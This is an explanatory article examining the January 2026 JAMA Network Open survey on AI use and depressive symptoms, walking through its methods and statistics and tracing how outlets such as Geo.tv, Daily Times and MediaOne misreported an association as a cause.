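# How the world's press reported the January 2026 JAMA Network Open study of AI use and depression

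## What the survey asked and what it found

On 21 January 2026 the medical journal JAMA Network Open published a survey of 20,847 US adults in which people who used artificial intelligence (AI) every day reported somewhat more symptoms of depression than people who never used it. News outlets in several countries reported the study within weeks. The Pakistani news site Geo.tv made a causal claim in its headline, *Using AI for emotional advice causes depression, anxiety*. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) had reported only that AI use was "significantly associated" with greater depressive symptoms, and that further work would have to show whether the link was causal.

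Because of how it collected answers, the survey could show an association between AI use and depression but could not show that one caused the other. Two things are associated when they occur together more often than they would by chance, whatever the reason.

### The sample and the questions

The answers came from the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP-50), a recurring survey of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, formerly called the COVID States Project. Wave 35, which included the questions on AI, ran from 20 April to 27 May 2025. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning each person answered once. PureSpectrum, a company that pools commercial survey panels, supplied the respondents, adults who had opted in to a general opinion survey. Quotas in each state balanced age, gender, race and ethnicity. The researchers then weighted the answers to match census figures on those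 traits and on education, region and urban or rural residence.

Quotas and weights correct for measured traits, but not for whatever else makes a person join an online survey panel. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by contrast, surveyed 5,119 adults from a panel recruited by random selection, which lets Pew state a margin of error. After refusals and dropouts, however, the cumulative response rate was just 3%, so random selection does not guarantee an unbiased sample either. Perlis and colleagues conceded that they could not estimate a response rate or the associated bias, but pointed to earlier checks in which their survey agreed with probability-sampled polls and administrative data.

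The survey's central question was "How often do you use the following technologies or products?" For the item "Artificial intelligence (AI)", respondents chose one of seven answers ranging from never to multiple times a day. The wording did not mention chatbots or specify whether to count voice assistants or the AI summaries above search results. The researchers anticipated part of this problem and asked again using terms such as "generative AI", and the answers were nearly identical. That makes the word "generative" in their title defensible, but it does not show which products respondents had in mind.

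Some people who had used AI may have answered that they never had. In *AI across America* (2025), a report by the same project, CHIP50, half of US adults reported using at least one major AI tool. That report drew on nearly 21,000 respondents, so it probably used the same survey wave. In the JAMA Network Open sample, 54.4% answered "never", so only about 46% reported any use. Weighting may account for some of the gap. The rest could be people who had tried ChatGPT but did not think of it when asked about "artificial intelligence".

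Respondents also reported what they used AI for, choosing one or more of three options: personal use, work and school. The survey did not define "personal use", which could include planning a holiday, looking up a rash or confiding in a chatbot. It therefore did not measure emotional support, so any claim about emotional advice goes beyond the data, whether or not it is a claim about cause.

Most people who reported personal use were probably not turning to chatbots for emotional support. In the CHIP-50 sample, 38.2% reported personal use in 2025. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of US adults had used chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The two surveys are nine months apart and differ in method, so the comparison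 is only rough.

The vagueness of the box matters because different uses may be associated with different moods. Lee's commentary on the paper, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* (2026), divided personal use into solving practical problems, seeking guidance or reassurance, and returning to AI for company. Lee predicted that companionship and emotional validation would have the stronger association with depressive symptoms. *Beyond Frequency* (2026), a survey of Chinese university students, partly tested this. How often students used generative AI was not associated with their depressive symptoms, but what they used it for was. Students who used it to search for information reported fewer symptoms. Those who used it for chat or companionship reported more, but so did those who used it for writing help or programming, and the coefficients for these two uses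 (0.060 and 0.057) were larger than the one for companionship (0.039). All of these coefficients are tiny, and they give Lee's prediction mixed support at best.

### How the PHQ-9 works

The survey measured mood with the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Each question asks how often one symptom of major depression, such as poor sleep or trouble concentrating, has been a problem over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points). The answers add up to a score between 0 and 27. A score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate depressive symptoms, and clinicians typically use it as the threshold for referring someone to treatment.

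A score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 is a screening result, not a diagnosis. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 100 studies of 44,503 people who had also had a diagnostic interview. Measured against interviews of the kind that trained clinicians conduct, a cut-off of 10 caught 85% of the people with major depression and correctly cleared 85% of those without it. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 have major depression, about the proportion in the pooled studies, the questionnaire would pick out 85 of the 100 but also 135 of the other 900, so most of the 220 people at or above the cut-off would not have the disorder. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) concluded that counting everyone at 10 or above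 substantially overstates how common depression is.

In the CHIP-50 wave, 26.5% of respondents met that cut-off. Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, applied the same cut-off to a federal health survey that uses probability sampling, and found that 13.1% of people aged 12 and over met it between August 2021 and August 2023. Leaving out the teenagers would widen the gap, since they had the highest rate of any age group. The later date and different setting may explain some of the difference, but people who join online panels may also be more distressed than people who do not. A sample like that can still contain a real association, but it is a poor guide to how many Americans have depressive symptoms. Perlis and colleagues call the sample "nationally representative" in their abstract, which seems too strong.

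### What the answers showed

In the survey, 2,152 people, or 10.3% of the sample, reported using AI daily, split almost evenly between "every day" and "multiple times a day". Of these daily users, 87.1% reported personal use, 48.0% work use and 11.4% school use. They were more often male and urban than other respondents, and tended to be younger, better educated and better paid.

Because those traits are themselves linked to depression, Perlis and colleagues used regression models to estimate the difference in PHQ-9 score between groups of users while holding age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural setting constant. They report each difference as a coefficient, β, in points on the questionnaire. People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with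 the data, allowing for sampling chance) of 0.55 to 1.62. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users (0.35 to 1.37). If AI lowered mood in proportion to use, the heaviest users should have had the higher estimate, but the two intervals overlap too much to conclude much from the order. Results from short questionnaires on anxiety and irritability were similar.

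Income does not seem to explain the association. Brody and Hughes found depression about three times as common in families below the poverty line as in the best-off families, and daily AI users were richer than average, which should have lowered their depression scores. They were also younger than average, which would have raised their scores. The raw averages, 7.4 for daily users and 6.3 for everyone else, differ by about as much as the adjusted averages.

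The researchers also tested whether heavy social media use explained the association. How often people used AI was unrelated to how often they used or posted on social media, and adding social media use to the models did not change the association.

When the researchers added the three purposes to the model, personal use was associated with a score 0.31 points higher (0.10 to 0.52). Work and school use had no statistically significant association, meaning that chance could plausibly account for any differences. In the abstract, Perlis and colleagues list personal use among "the highest estimates", but 0.31 points is less than a third of the difference for daily use and is high only compared with work and school use. A significant result for personal use and non-significant results for the other two do not establish that the purposes differ from one another, which would take a direct comparison.

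The researchers did compare age groups directly, and the association differed significantly between them. They then fitted a separate model for each group.

| Age group | Daily users in the sample | Difference in PHQ-9 points (95% interval) | Odds ratio for a score of 10 or more (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 214 | not significant | not significant |
| 25–44 | 1,159 | 1.22 (0.70 to 1.74) | 1.32 (1.13 to 1.54) |
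| 45–64 | 624 | 1.38 (0.72 to 2.05) | 1.54 (1.24 to 1.92) |
| 65 and over | 155 | not significant | not significant |

The estimates were highest for people aged 45 to 64, although the Key Points summary at the top of the paper highlights "younger users". The intervals for the two middle age groups overlap, so it is uncertain which group's estimate should be higher. The null results for the youngest and oldest groups are also weak evidence, because with 214 and 155 daily users respectively, the survey could easily have missed a one-point difference.

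### How large the difference is

The most widely reported figure from the paper was 30%. It comes from an odds ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46) for at least moderate depressive symptoms among daily users. The paper's Key Points describe this as "30% greater" odds, which is correct, but few readers are used to thinking in odds.

Odds are the number of people who have something divided by the number who do not. If one person in four reaches the threshold, the share is 25%, but the odds are one to three, or 0.33. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. It is close to the risk ratio, which is the ratio of the two groups' shares, when the outcome is rare, but it exaggerates the difference between the groups when the outcome is common. Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, put the dividing line at roughly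 10%. As an example of ignoring it, they cited a news article which reported that drinkers with signs of alcohol dependence were six times more likely to feel aggressive when drinking, although the shares in the underlying study gave a ratio of about three.

Depressive symptoms were well above 10% in this sample, so converting the odds to probabilities makes a difference. Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9% scored 10 or more, which is odds of 0.35 (25.9 divided by 74.1). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.29 gives odds of 0.45, or a share of about 31% (0.45 divided by 1.45). Daily users were therefore about 20% more likely to reach the threshold, not 30%, and about five more in every 100 reached it than the base rate would predict. The same calculation for the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 11% to 30%, so the 30% in the headlines is at the very top of the plausible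 range.

The raw shares, before any adjustment, were 32.0% of daily users against 25.9% of the rest, a ratio of 1.24.

This arithmetic is approximate. Gallis and Turner warn that no simple formula turns an adjusted odds ratio into an accurate risk ratio, and the 25.9% is a raw share while the 1.29 comes from a weighted model. The comparison group is also somewhat unclear. The methods section divides respondents into those who used AI at least daily and those who used it less, which implies that the odds ratio compares daily users with everyone else, including people who never used AI, but the main text does not make this explicit. This uncertainty makes little difference to the result. For any base rate between 20% and 30%, an odds ratio of 1.29 means that daily users were 19% to 22% more likely to reach the threshold. At the federal survey's rate of 13.1%, they would be 24% more likely to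 reach it, and the extra cases would fall from five in every 100 to about three. For people aged 45 to 64, whose odds ratio was 1.54, a base rate between 20% and 26% implies that daily users were about 35% to 39% more likely to reach the threshold.

The difference in average score is small. PHQ-9 scores in the sample had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 6.7 points, so a difference of 1.08 points is about 0.16 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve (they do not quite, because many people score near zero), a randomly chosen daily user would score higher than a randomly chosen non-user 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

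Patients' own reports offer another way to judge the size of the gap between daily users and non-users. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 people in UK primary care and found that patients became more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same when their PHQ-9 score fell by about two points. The gap between daily users and non-users is about half that. The comparison is loose, because Kounali and colleagues tracked change within patients who had sought help, while the JAMA Network Open paper compares different groups of people. An average difference of one point could also mean either that all daily users feel very slightly worse or that a few feel much worse and the rest feel no different.

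### Three readings of one association

A cross-sectional survey records mood and AI use at the same time, so the same results would fit at least three different explanations.

One way AI use might worsen mood is displacement, in which time on a device crowds out exercise and company. David Harley of the British Psychological Society raised this possibility in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, a set of comments for journalists, but noted that the researchers do not propose it in their paper. The researchers cite an earlier analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and reduced social engagement.

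Low mood might instead lead people to use AI. Someone who is lonely, or who finds other people hard work, has reason to prefer a conversation partner that is always available and makes no demands. Lee considers this explanation equally plausible, and it fits the result for personal use just as well as the first.

Or a third factor, called a confounder, might drive both AI use and depression, making them appear linked even if neither affects the other. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, gave social isolation as an example in the Science Media Centre comments. An isolated person may have more time for a chatbot and more reason to be unhappy, in which case taking the chatbot away would not make them any happier. The models adjusted for income, age and the other traits on the list, but they could not adjust for isolation or for earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which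 the researchers name as a possible confounder.

Perlis and colleagues wrote that their results fit the idea that personal AI use causes depressive symptoms, but are "equally consistent with greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use, or with neither". The regression models cannot show which explanation is right, because the analyst chooses which variable to treat as the outcome, and the association would remain if AI use were the outcome and mood the predictor. The timing of the questions does not settle it either, since the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks and the AI question covers a habit with no start date.

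Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, doubted in the same comments that there was much to explain. He argued that people with depression tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which alone could produce a false correlation. He also called the evidence for any correlation very weak, which is hard to reconcile with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.46 that excludes 1, the value for no difference. But his point about misreporting still holds, because a confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling, not for people misjudging their own habits. Ellis thought that correcting for such errors might eliminate the effect. The survey had no usage logs to check people's answers against.

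Telling the first reading from the second requires questioning the same people more than once. Some people had answered more than once in earlier waves of the team's survey. The team's analysis of those waves, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, May 2026), found no significant effect of frequent AI use on later depressive symptoms.

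## What reporters were given on the day

JAMA's press notice for the study was two sentences long. The first gave the finding that AI use "was significantly associated with greater depressive symptoms" and that the size of the association varied with age. The second was a call for further work on "whether these associations are causal" and on why the age groups differed. The notice copied the conclusion of the abstract by Perlis and colleagues word for word, except that it spelled out "artificial intelligence". Journalists could see it early under embargo, which meant holding their stories until a set time. The paper came out at 16:00 UK time on 21 January.

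That notice gave reporters no grounds for writing that AI causes depression. Its careful wording was partly the policy of the journal's publisher, the American Medical Association (AMA). In AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, an editor explains that AMA style allows causal language only for randomised clinical trials and controlled laboratory experiments. Researchers reporting other kinds of study may argue in their discussion section that an association might be causal, but they may not present the finding itself as causal. Because the journal would have required "associated" for any survey, the word doesn't show how likely Perlis and colleagues thought a causal link was.

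Using the word "association" also does less to keep readers from inferring a cause than the policy implies. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022) had reviewers rate the words that medical papers use to link one thing with another, and over half thought "association" carried at least some causal meaning. JAMA's notice ends with a stronger hint of cause, a call for work to explain "heterogeneous effects". Statisticians often use "effect" for any estimated difference between groups, but most other people take it to mean something that a cause produces.

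The notice also contained no numbers, which was a more practical shortcoming. It omitted the size of the difference, the number of people surveyed and the ages at which the association appeared. A reporter who wanted any of these had to open the paper, which begins with the Key Points box.

### The wording of the Key Points

The Key Points are divided into Question, Findings and Meaning. Findings contains most of the figures that later appeared in the news: 20,847 adults, 10.3% using AI daily, 5.3% using it several times a day, and odds 30% greater. Perlis and colleagues did not mention in any of the three parts that the survey could not establish cause. Under Meaning, they called for research into the "nature and mechanism of this association", from which a lay reader could easily conclude that AI was already known to affect mood and that only the details were missing.

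The press notice included the caveat about cause but no figures. A reporter in a hurry could take everything needed for a short news item, including the figures, from the Key Points, which omit the caveat. The abstract has both, but it is long and full of regression coefficients.

The Findings sentence links greater AI use to "modest increases in depressive symptoms". People who work with regression models commonly use "increases" as shorthand for a difference between groups, and here the predicted score is about a point higher for daily users than for non-users. The results section uses the same word but adds "compared with nonuse", which makes the meaning clear. Without that phrase, the sentence in the Key Points seems to describe people whose symptoms got worse as they used AI more. Each person answered the survey only once, so it could not have shown anyone getting worse. "Modestly higher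 levels of depressive symptoms" would have avoided the problem, and Perlis and colleagues did write "greater" in their conclusions. "Increases" is not an explicitly causal word, which may be why editors applying the AMA's rule left it in.

Other writers made the finding sound even more like a change over time. Kaldi, in *Is AI use linked to depression?*, summarised the paper for Scimex, a site on which the Australian Science Media Centre posts research news for journalists. He worded his headline cautiously, as a question with the verb "linked". But he wrote of modest increases in depressive symptoms "in the users", which presents a difference between groups as a change in the people in one of them. Malay Mail (2026) published a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the odds of depression among daily users had "jumped" by 30%.

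The same sentence in the Key Points contains a smaller slip. It says the 30% refers to the odds of "at least moderate depression", while the abstract says "at least moderate depressive symptoms", which accurately describes a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Dropping "symptoms" makes a screening result look like an illness. HealthDay, a US health news service, wrote that daily users were about 30% more likely to "suffer from" at least moderate levels of depression. HealthDay also left out "symptoms", and it misread odds as likelihood, although the researchers had correctly written "odds" in the Key Points.

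Kaldi's Scimex page did at least put JAMA's two sentences directly below his summary, so a journalist who used it had the figures and the call for work on causation on one screen. The page also repeated the least defensible phrase in the Key Points, which concerned age.

### How one paper produced two vulnerable age groups

Perlis and colleagues ended their Findings sentence with "particularly among younger users". Their results do not support this on any ordinary meaning of "younger". Daily users had significantly higher odds of at least moderate symptoms at ages 25 to 44 (odds ratio 1.32) and 45 to 64 (1.54). The association was not significant among those aged 18 to 24, the youngest group. The researchers reported the highest estimates for both middle groups in the abstract, but singled out people aged 45 to 64 in the first paragraph of the discussion, saying their odds were "50% greater"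 if they used AI daily.

The paper contains no explanation for the mismatch, so the two offered here are guesses. "Younger" may have been shorthand for "under 65", since the association was also not significant in the oldest group. Or it may have been mistakenly carried over from a result about AI use rather than depression, in which the odds of daily use were about a quarter as high for people aged 65 and over as for people aged 18 to 24.

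The phrase was easy to believe. In his commentary on the paper, Lee wrote that if AI were simply eroding people's social abilities, one might expect the strongest association among young adults, who are the most immersed in digital technology. A reporter who expected the same would have had little reason to check the Key Points against the results. Lee suggested that the middle-aged might stand out because they are more likely to be dealing with work stress, caring duties or strained marriages, and might use AI in place of conversations that take more effort. He offered this as an interpretation to test, and criticised Perlis and colleagues for discussing their age findings too briefly. A longer discussion might also have exposed the contradiction before publication.

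Which group a news report named therefore depended on which part of the paper its writer had used. The Star's *Survey suggests link between chatbot dependency and depression* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa in a Malaysian newspaper, quoted the Key Points sentence in full, including "younger users". Anadolu also named younger users as the vulnerable group, while HealthDay named middle-aged adults. HealthDay probably relied on the paper's discussion section, since it also quoted the opening sentence of that section in slightly altered form, and the figure for ages 45 to 64 comes in the next sentence.

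Gamble (2026) included both age descriptions in *Mass General Study*, a short item for health care workers that summarised a report by the medical news site MedPage Today. She wrote that the association held "particularly among individuals aged 25 to 64". Two sentences later, she recommended that professionals monitor patients who use AI, "especially in younger adults".

epocrates' *Daily AI use tied to higher depressive symptoms* (2026), a digest for clinicians published the day after the paper, reported "the strongest associations" among younger users. From this it drew the "clinical takeaway" that doctors should discuss AI use with patients, "particularly younger adults". A doctor who took that to mean patients under 45 would ask one of the two age groups with a significant association but neglect the other, which had the higher estimate. If the doctor took it to mean students, they would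 concentrate on patients for whom the survey had found no significant association.

The "middle-aged" version is closer to the numbers, but it also goes beyond what the survey can support. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals of the two middle groups suggests that, if their true odds ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms*, HMP Global Learning Network's trade report for clinicians, gave the safest summary. It put the strongest associations at ages 25 to 64 without ranking one group above the other. The published abstract contained all the information needed for that summary.

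### Three outside opinions

The UK Science Media Centre, a press office that collects scientists' reactions to new research, issued comments on the study from three academics, so reporters could get an independent view without contacting scientists themselves.

Chris Ferguson was the most dismissive. He thought most of the effects were "near zero" and, even if real, too trivial "to be worth worrying about". He also warned that during a moral panic about technology, people hype weak evidence to frighten the public, and that such fear can be profitable.

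David Ellis objected mainly to the measurements. The paper's title refers to AI "use", but the researchers had only people's own reports of their use, which studies of smartphones and social media have shown to be a poor measure of actual use. He called it "equally plausible" that AI use leads to depression, that depression leads to AI use or that a confounder explains both. He added that the true direction might be the reverse of what the title implies, which is a little unfair because the title only joins the two with "and". Ellis also gave reporters the best plain summary of the finding they had. People who report using AI, he wrote, "also report slightly higher depression scores after controlling for some other factors". He mentioned no increase or diagnosis, and he made clear that both measurements were self-reports.

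David Harley was more favourable, calling the study "a well-conducted piece of quantitative research" with a decent sample and standard measures. He considered it a fairly straightforward replication of earlier findings on social media, smartphones and video games. His main criticism was that the three categories of use (personal, work and school) are "not very informative", because what matters is what the person wanted from the AI, such as emotional advice, information or help with their writing. He also doubted whether the results would carry over to other countries, where people may use AI differently, a caveat especially relevant to newsrooms outside the United States.

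Ferguson and Harley disagree about whether there is a correlation worth discussing, and Harley has the better case that one exists. The confidence interval makes sampling chance a poor explanation, and similar results for other technologies make a fluke even less likely. Those results do not make a causal link more likely, though. If the earlier surveys also relied on self-reports and asked all their questions at one time, they could all share the same error.

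Ferguson is closer to right about the size of the association. The raw averages in the paper imply a correlation of about 0.05 between daily AI use and PHQ-9 score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Daily use would therefore account for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in scores. The result could still matter, because before any adjustment, the share of people who reached the threshold for at least moderate symptoms was about six percentage points higher among daily users than among everyone else. If AI caused those extra cases, that would be a serious problem given how many people use it, but if it didn't, the difference would be no reason to avoid AI. The survey could not determine the cause, so Ferguson's reassurance is more confident than the evidence supports.

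Harley also misread the researchers' finding of no correlation between AI use and social media use, suggesting that AI could be affecting "a whole different set of users". A correlation of zero means only that heavy AI users are about as likely as anyone else to be heavy social media users. Two separate groups would have produced a strongly negative correlation. In the sample, 21.7% of daily AI users were on social media at least daily, against 19.7% of everyone else.

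None of the three thought the study had shown that AI causes depression, and for a reporter deciding on a headline, that mattered more than their disagreements. Any one of their comments would have been enough to correct a headline claiming the study had shown this.

The comments seem to have had little influence on the coverage. Searches for their wording turn up no January news report that quotes Ferguson, Ellis or Harley, although reporters may have read the comments without quoting them, and broadcasts are harder to search. Some outlets found other outside experts. HealthDay quoted Sunny Tang, and NBC News also quoted one in a report reposted as 1001rss' *Using AI for advice or other personal reasons linked to depression*. The NBC report's first sentence is about people who turn to chatbots "for emotional support or other personal reasons". The survey had asked only about "personal use",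 and Harley had noted that this category could not separate emotional advice from other purposes.

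## Pakistan: how "linked to" became "causes"

The first sentence of an article on Geo.tv, the website of the Pakistani television channel Geo News, repeats NBC's opening words, "for emotional support or other personal reasons", which are not in the paper. Geo.tv named the study and the journal but no other news outlet. Seven identical words in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence, though, so its writer probably worked from the NBC report or a copy of it. Yahoo News also carried the report, according to the Geisel School of Medicine at Dartmouth, whose website lists it because it quotes one of the school's professors.

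The Geisel School of Medicine gives NBC's headline as *Using AI for Advice or Other Personal Reasons Is Linked to Depression And Anxiety*. Geo.tv's headline has "causes" in place of "linked to", and "emotional advice" in place of "advice or other personal reasons". Either change alone would have made the headline wrong, because the survey did not test causation or ask about emotional advice. NBC's "other personal reasons" was clumsy, but it was the part of the headline closest to what the survey asked.

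### Three strengths of claim in one article

Geo.tv made three causal claims of different strengths. It wrote in its first sentence that relying on AI for emotional support "could prove damaging", and in its second that the study "warns" that such use "can cause depression and anxiety". In the headline, it wrote that such use "causes" them. As a claim about cause, only the first is compatible with the paper, because it leaves open the possibility that such use is harmless.

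"Can cause" limits the claim to some people but still treats AI as a cause. Someone who writes that peanuts can cause a fatal reaction means that they do so in some people, and has no doubt that the peanuts are the cause. "May cause" would have expressed the doubt that Perlis and colleagues had raised about whether AI affects mood at all.

The researchers did not warn the public about anything either. They ended by recommending that other researchers running randomised trials of the benefits of AI measure mood and anxiety as well as productivity. The word "warns" may help explain how "causes" got in, since a warning implies a harm, but that is a guess. JAMA's press notice, the paper and NBC's headline contain no causal claim, so the claim probably originated at Geo.tv, unless its writer took it from some intermediate copy.

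Further down, Geo.tv reported Perlis as saying that people who used AI daily for personal reasons "were more likely to experience moderate anxiety and depression", which does not support the article's headline. A survey can support this kind of comparison between groups, but the sentence combines two results. Perlis and colleagues estimated one difference for how often people used AI and another for what they used it for, and reported no separate result for people who used it daily *and* for personal reasons.

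"Moderate anxiety" is not a category in the paper either. The survey measured anxiety with a two-question screen, on which a score of 3 or more counts as probable generalised anxiety. Daily users averaged 1.8 and everyone else 1.6, both well below the cut-off.

Geo.tv also attributed to Perlis the remark that "most AI exposure comes through chatbots", which it ran beneath the headline. The remark is not in the paper, and the survey did not ask which products people used. Perlis presumably made it in an interview. It may well be true, but it looks like one of the study's results when it appears under a headline about the study.

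The article left out all the available caveats about cause. If the writer did use NBC's report, these included a quotation from Nicholas Jacobson, an associate professor of biomedical data science and psychiatry at the Geisel School of Medicine. "We don't know enough about this," he told NBC, adding that more studies should look at why "those groups in particular are more likely to use this". He was asking about the people who use AI as much as its effects on them. The cautions that Geo.tv did print were that general-purpose chatbots "can prove problematic" and that nobody should use AI in place of therapy. Both are reasonable, but they add to the impression that the study had found a danger, and neither would lead a reader to doubt the evidence.

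The article also omits the size of the difference. Its only percentage is 87.1%, which it misreports. It does not mention that the researchers called the association modest, or that about two-thirds of the daily users scored below the threshold for moderate depressive symptoms.

### How 87.1% of daily users became 87.1% of everyone

According to Geo.tv, "nearly 87.1 percent of the participants" turned to AI for advice, comfort or suggestions about their own lives. In the paper, 87.1% is the share of *daily users* who reported personal use (1,875 of 2,152). The same percentage of all 20,847 participants would be about 18,200 people, nearly ten times as many.

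Perlis and colleagues reported in the same paper that the share for the whole sample was 38.2%. It could not have been 87.1%, because more than half of the participants said they never used AI.

The mistake is easy to make because the sentence in the paper begins "Among daily users" and then gives the figure as "1875 participants (87.1%)". Anyone who skips the first three words could take 87.1% as a share of all participants. MediaOne's *Study Raises Concerns Over Using AI Chatbots For Emotional Support* (2026), an Indian report on the same study, kept those words and reported the figure correctly.

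But Geo.tv's larger distortion was to say that the 87.1% used AI for recommendations, emotional support and advice, when the survey had left "personal use" undefined. MediaOne gave a similar list but introduced it with "such as". Together, Geo.tv's two errors suggest that nearly nine in ten of the Americans surveyed were doing what the headline blames for depression. In Pew's survey, one in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support.

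Even when correctly reported, the 87.1% of daily users who reported personal use does little to distinguish them from occasional users. None of these outlets compared the two groups, though the paper's table of participants makes it possible. Of the 18,695 people who used AI less than daily, 11,338 never used it, which leaves 7,357 occasional users. If nobody who answered "never" went on to tick a purpose, 6,094 occasional users, or 83%, reported personal use, only four percentage points below the figure for daily users. Work use differs much more: 26% of occasional users reported it, against 48% of daily users. Most people who use AI use it for something personal, and daily users differ mainly in that many of them also use it for their jobs. An article that presents daily users as people who confide in chatbots emphasizes the purpose on which the two groups differ least, proportionally.

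### Questions printed as answers

Geo.tv reported that people aged 45 to 64 had experienced "trouble in concentration, sleep and eating" over the previous fortnight. This reads like a finding specific to that age group, but these are three of the nine items on the PHQ-9, which participants of all ages answered.

Perlis and colleagues reported total scores and the odds of scoring 10 or more, but no results for individual symptoms in any age group. A person can reach 10 with or without trouble sleeping, so a higher total for one group does not show which symptoms its members had. The 45-to-64 group had the highest estimates, which is probably why the age range and the symptoms appeared in the same sentence.

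The article attributed the symptoms to that group alone and so also left out the 25-to-44 group, which had a significant association too and contained more than half of the daily users. A 35-year-old reader would have concluded that the result was about older people.

### When the article appeared

The date of Geo.tv's article has to be inferred. Based on the release time given by the Science Media Centre, the paper came out at 21:00 Pakistan time on 21 January. Geo.tv numbers its articles, and this one has a slightly lower number than Geo News' *PM Shehbaz, other global leaders sign Trump-led Board of Peace charter* (2026), which reports a ceremony in Davos on 22 January. If the numbers run in order, the article went up late on 21 January or on 22 January, within about a day of the paper. It has no correction note, and "causes" is still in the headline.

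### The Daily Times version

The Pakistani newspaper Daily Times published *Using AI for emotional advice linked to anxiety, depression* (2026) at 18:02 on 22 January, 21 hours after the study came out. The headline is almost the same as Geo.tv's, but with "linked to" instead of "causes". The text is also close to Geo.tv's.

| Detail | Geo.tv | Daily Times | MediaOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the 87.1% were | "nearly 87.1 percent of the participants" | "nearly 87.1% of participants" | daily users |
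| Description of the sample | "mostly white men and women" | "predominantly white men and women" | US adults |
| Symptoms given for ages 45 to 64 | concentration, sleep, eating | concentration, sleep, eating | sadness, self-esteem, energy, motivation |
| General-purpose chatbots named | Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini | ChatGPT |
| Perlis's remark about chatbots | included | included | absent |

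Both articles put "nearly" before the 87.1% figure, which is the strongest sign that they are connected. Few writers would use the word with a figure given to one decimal place, and here it is also wrong, because 1,875 out of 2,152 is slightly more than 87.1%. Two writers could independently have misread who the 87.1% were, but it is much less likely that both would also have added "nearly" and listed the same three symptoms in the same order. One article was probably rewritten from the other, or both from an unidentified third.

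Geo.tv's version was probably the earlier one. It keeps the seven words from NBC's first sentence, while Daily Times has "personal advice and emotional guidance", which is further from NBC's wording. But Daily Times also has a detail that doesn't fit a simple rewrite of Geo.tv's version. It said daily users were more prone to anxiety and depression "compared to those who used AI less frequently", a comparison group that Geo.tv left out. The Daily Times writer may have looked at another source, or may just have added the obvious comparison.

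If Daily Times did work from Geo.tv's article, it changed the headline from a causal claim back into an association. But Daily Times still wrote in the report's second sentence that often turning to AI for guidance "can increase the likelihood of anxiety and depression". This is milder than "causes", since it allows that many users will come to no harm, but it is still a causal claim because it means that using AI this way changes the risk.

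Other material on the page makes the study look more alarming than it was. Below the paragraph with the 87.1% figure, Daily Times embedded a social media post in which an account called SA News Channel connects heavy AI use with declining critical thinking and "narcissistic dependency". The post dates from 10 January, eleven days before the paper came out, and is unrelated to it. A "Read More" link just above that paragraph leads to a story about "AI psychosis". A reader could easily mistake the post for a summary of the study, although neither the post nor the link is an error in the report itself.

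Daily Times also quoted Perlis as saying that AI "is not equipped to handle complex emotional or psychological needs". The quotation does not appear in Geo.tv's article, the paper or MediaOne's report, and no earlier source for it has been found.

The January report was still online on 5 June 2026 with no correction. Daily Times' *Young Europeans increasingly rely on AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026), published on 6 May, links to it under "Read More" after the first paragraph. That article covers an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of whom had talked to AI about intimate or sensitive matters.

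The link makes the January study look like evidence that such conversations harm young people. But the US survey had no participants under 18 and found no significant association among those aged 18 to 24. Unlike the European survey, it also included no questions about intimate conversations.

### What MediaOne kept

MediaOne published its report on 26 January, five days after the paper. It makes many of the same points as Geo.tv's report, in nearly the same order. Both credit the survey to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Perlis's hospital, although several of the paper's authors work at universities such as Northeastern and Rutgers. Both turn "personal use" into advice and emotional support, attach a list of symptoms to people aged 45 to 64, and contrast purpose-built mental health chatbots with general-purpose ones. The two lists of symptoms do not overlap, which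 would make sense if each writer had picked from a longer list in the same source. Neither outlet names a source, so a shared one is an inference.

MediaOne, unlike Geo.tv, included a caveat about cause. It reported Jodi Halpern, co-director of the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science and the Public at the University of California, Berkeley, as stressing that the study does not prove AI causes depression, and that people with more severe depression may be turning to AI more often. If the two outlets used the same source, Geo.tv's writer probably had Halpern's caveat and left it out. Even without it, the writer could have ruled out "causes" from the paper's abstract alone.

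MediaOne's version of Halpern's caveat leaves out the possibility of a confounder. It also comes in the last paragraph, where readers who stop early will miss it. Those readers would not be badly misled about cause, though, because the earlier paragraphs consistently describe an association: AI use "may be linked to" poorer mental health, and users were "more likely to report" symptoms.

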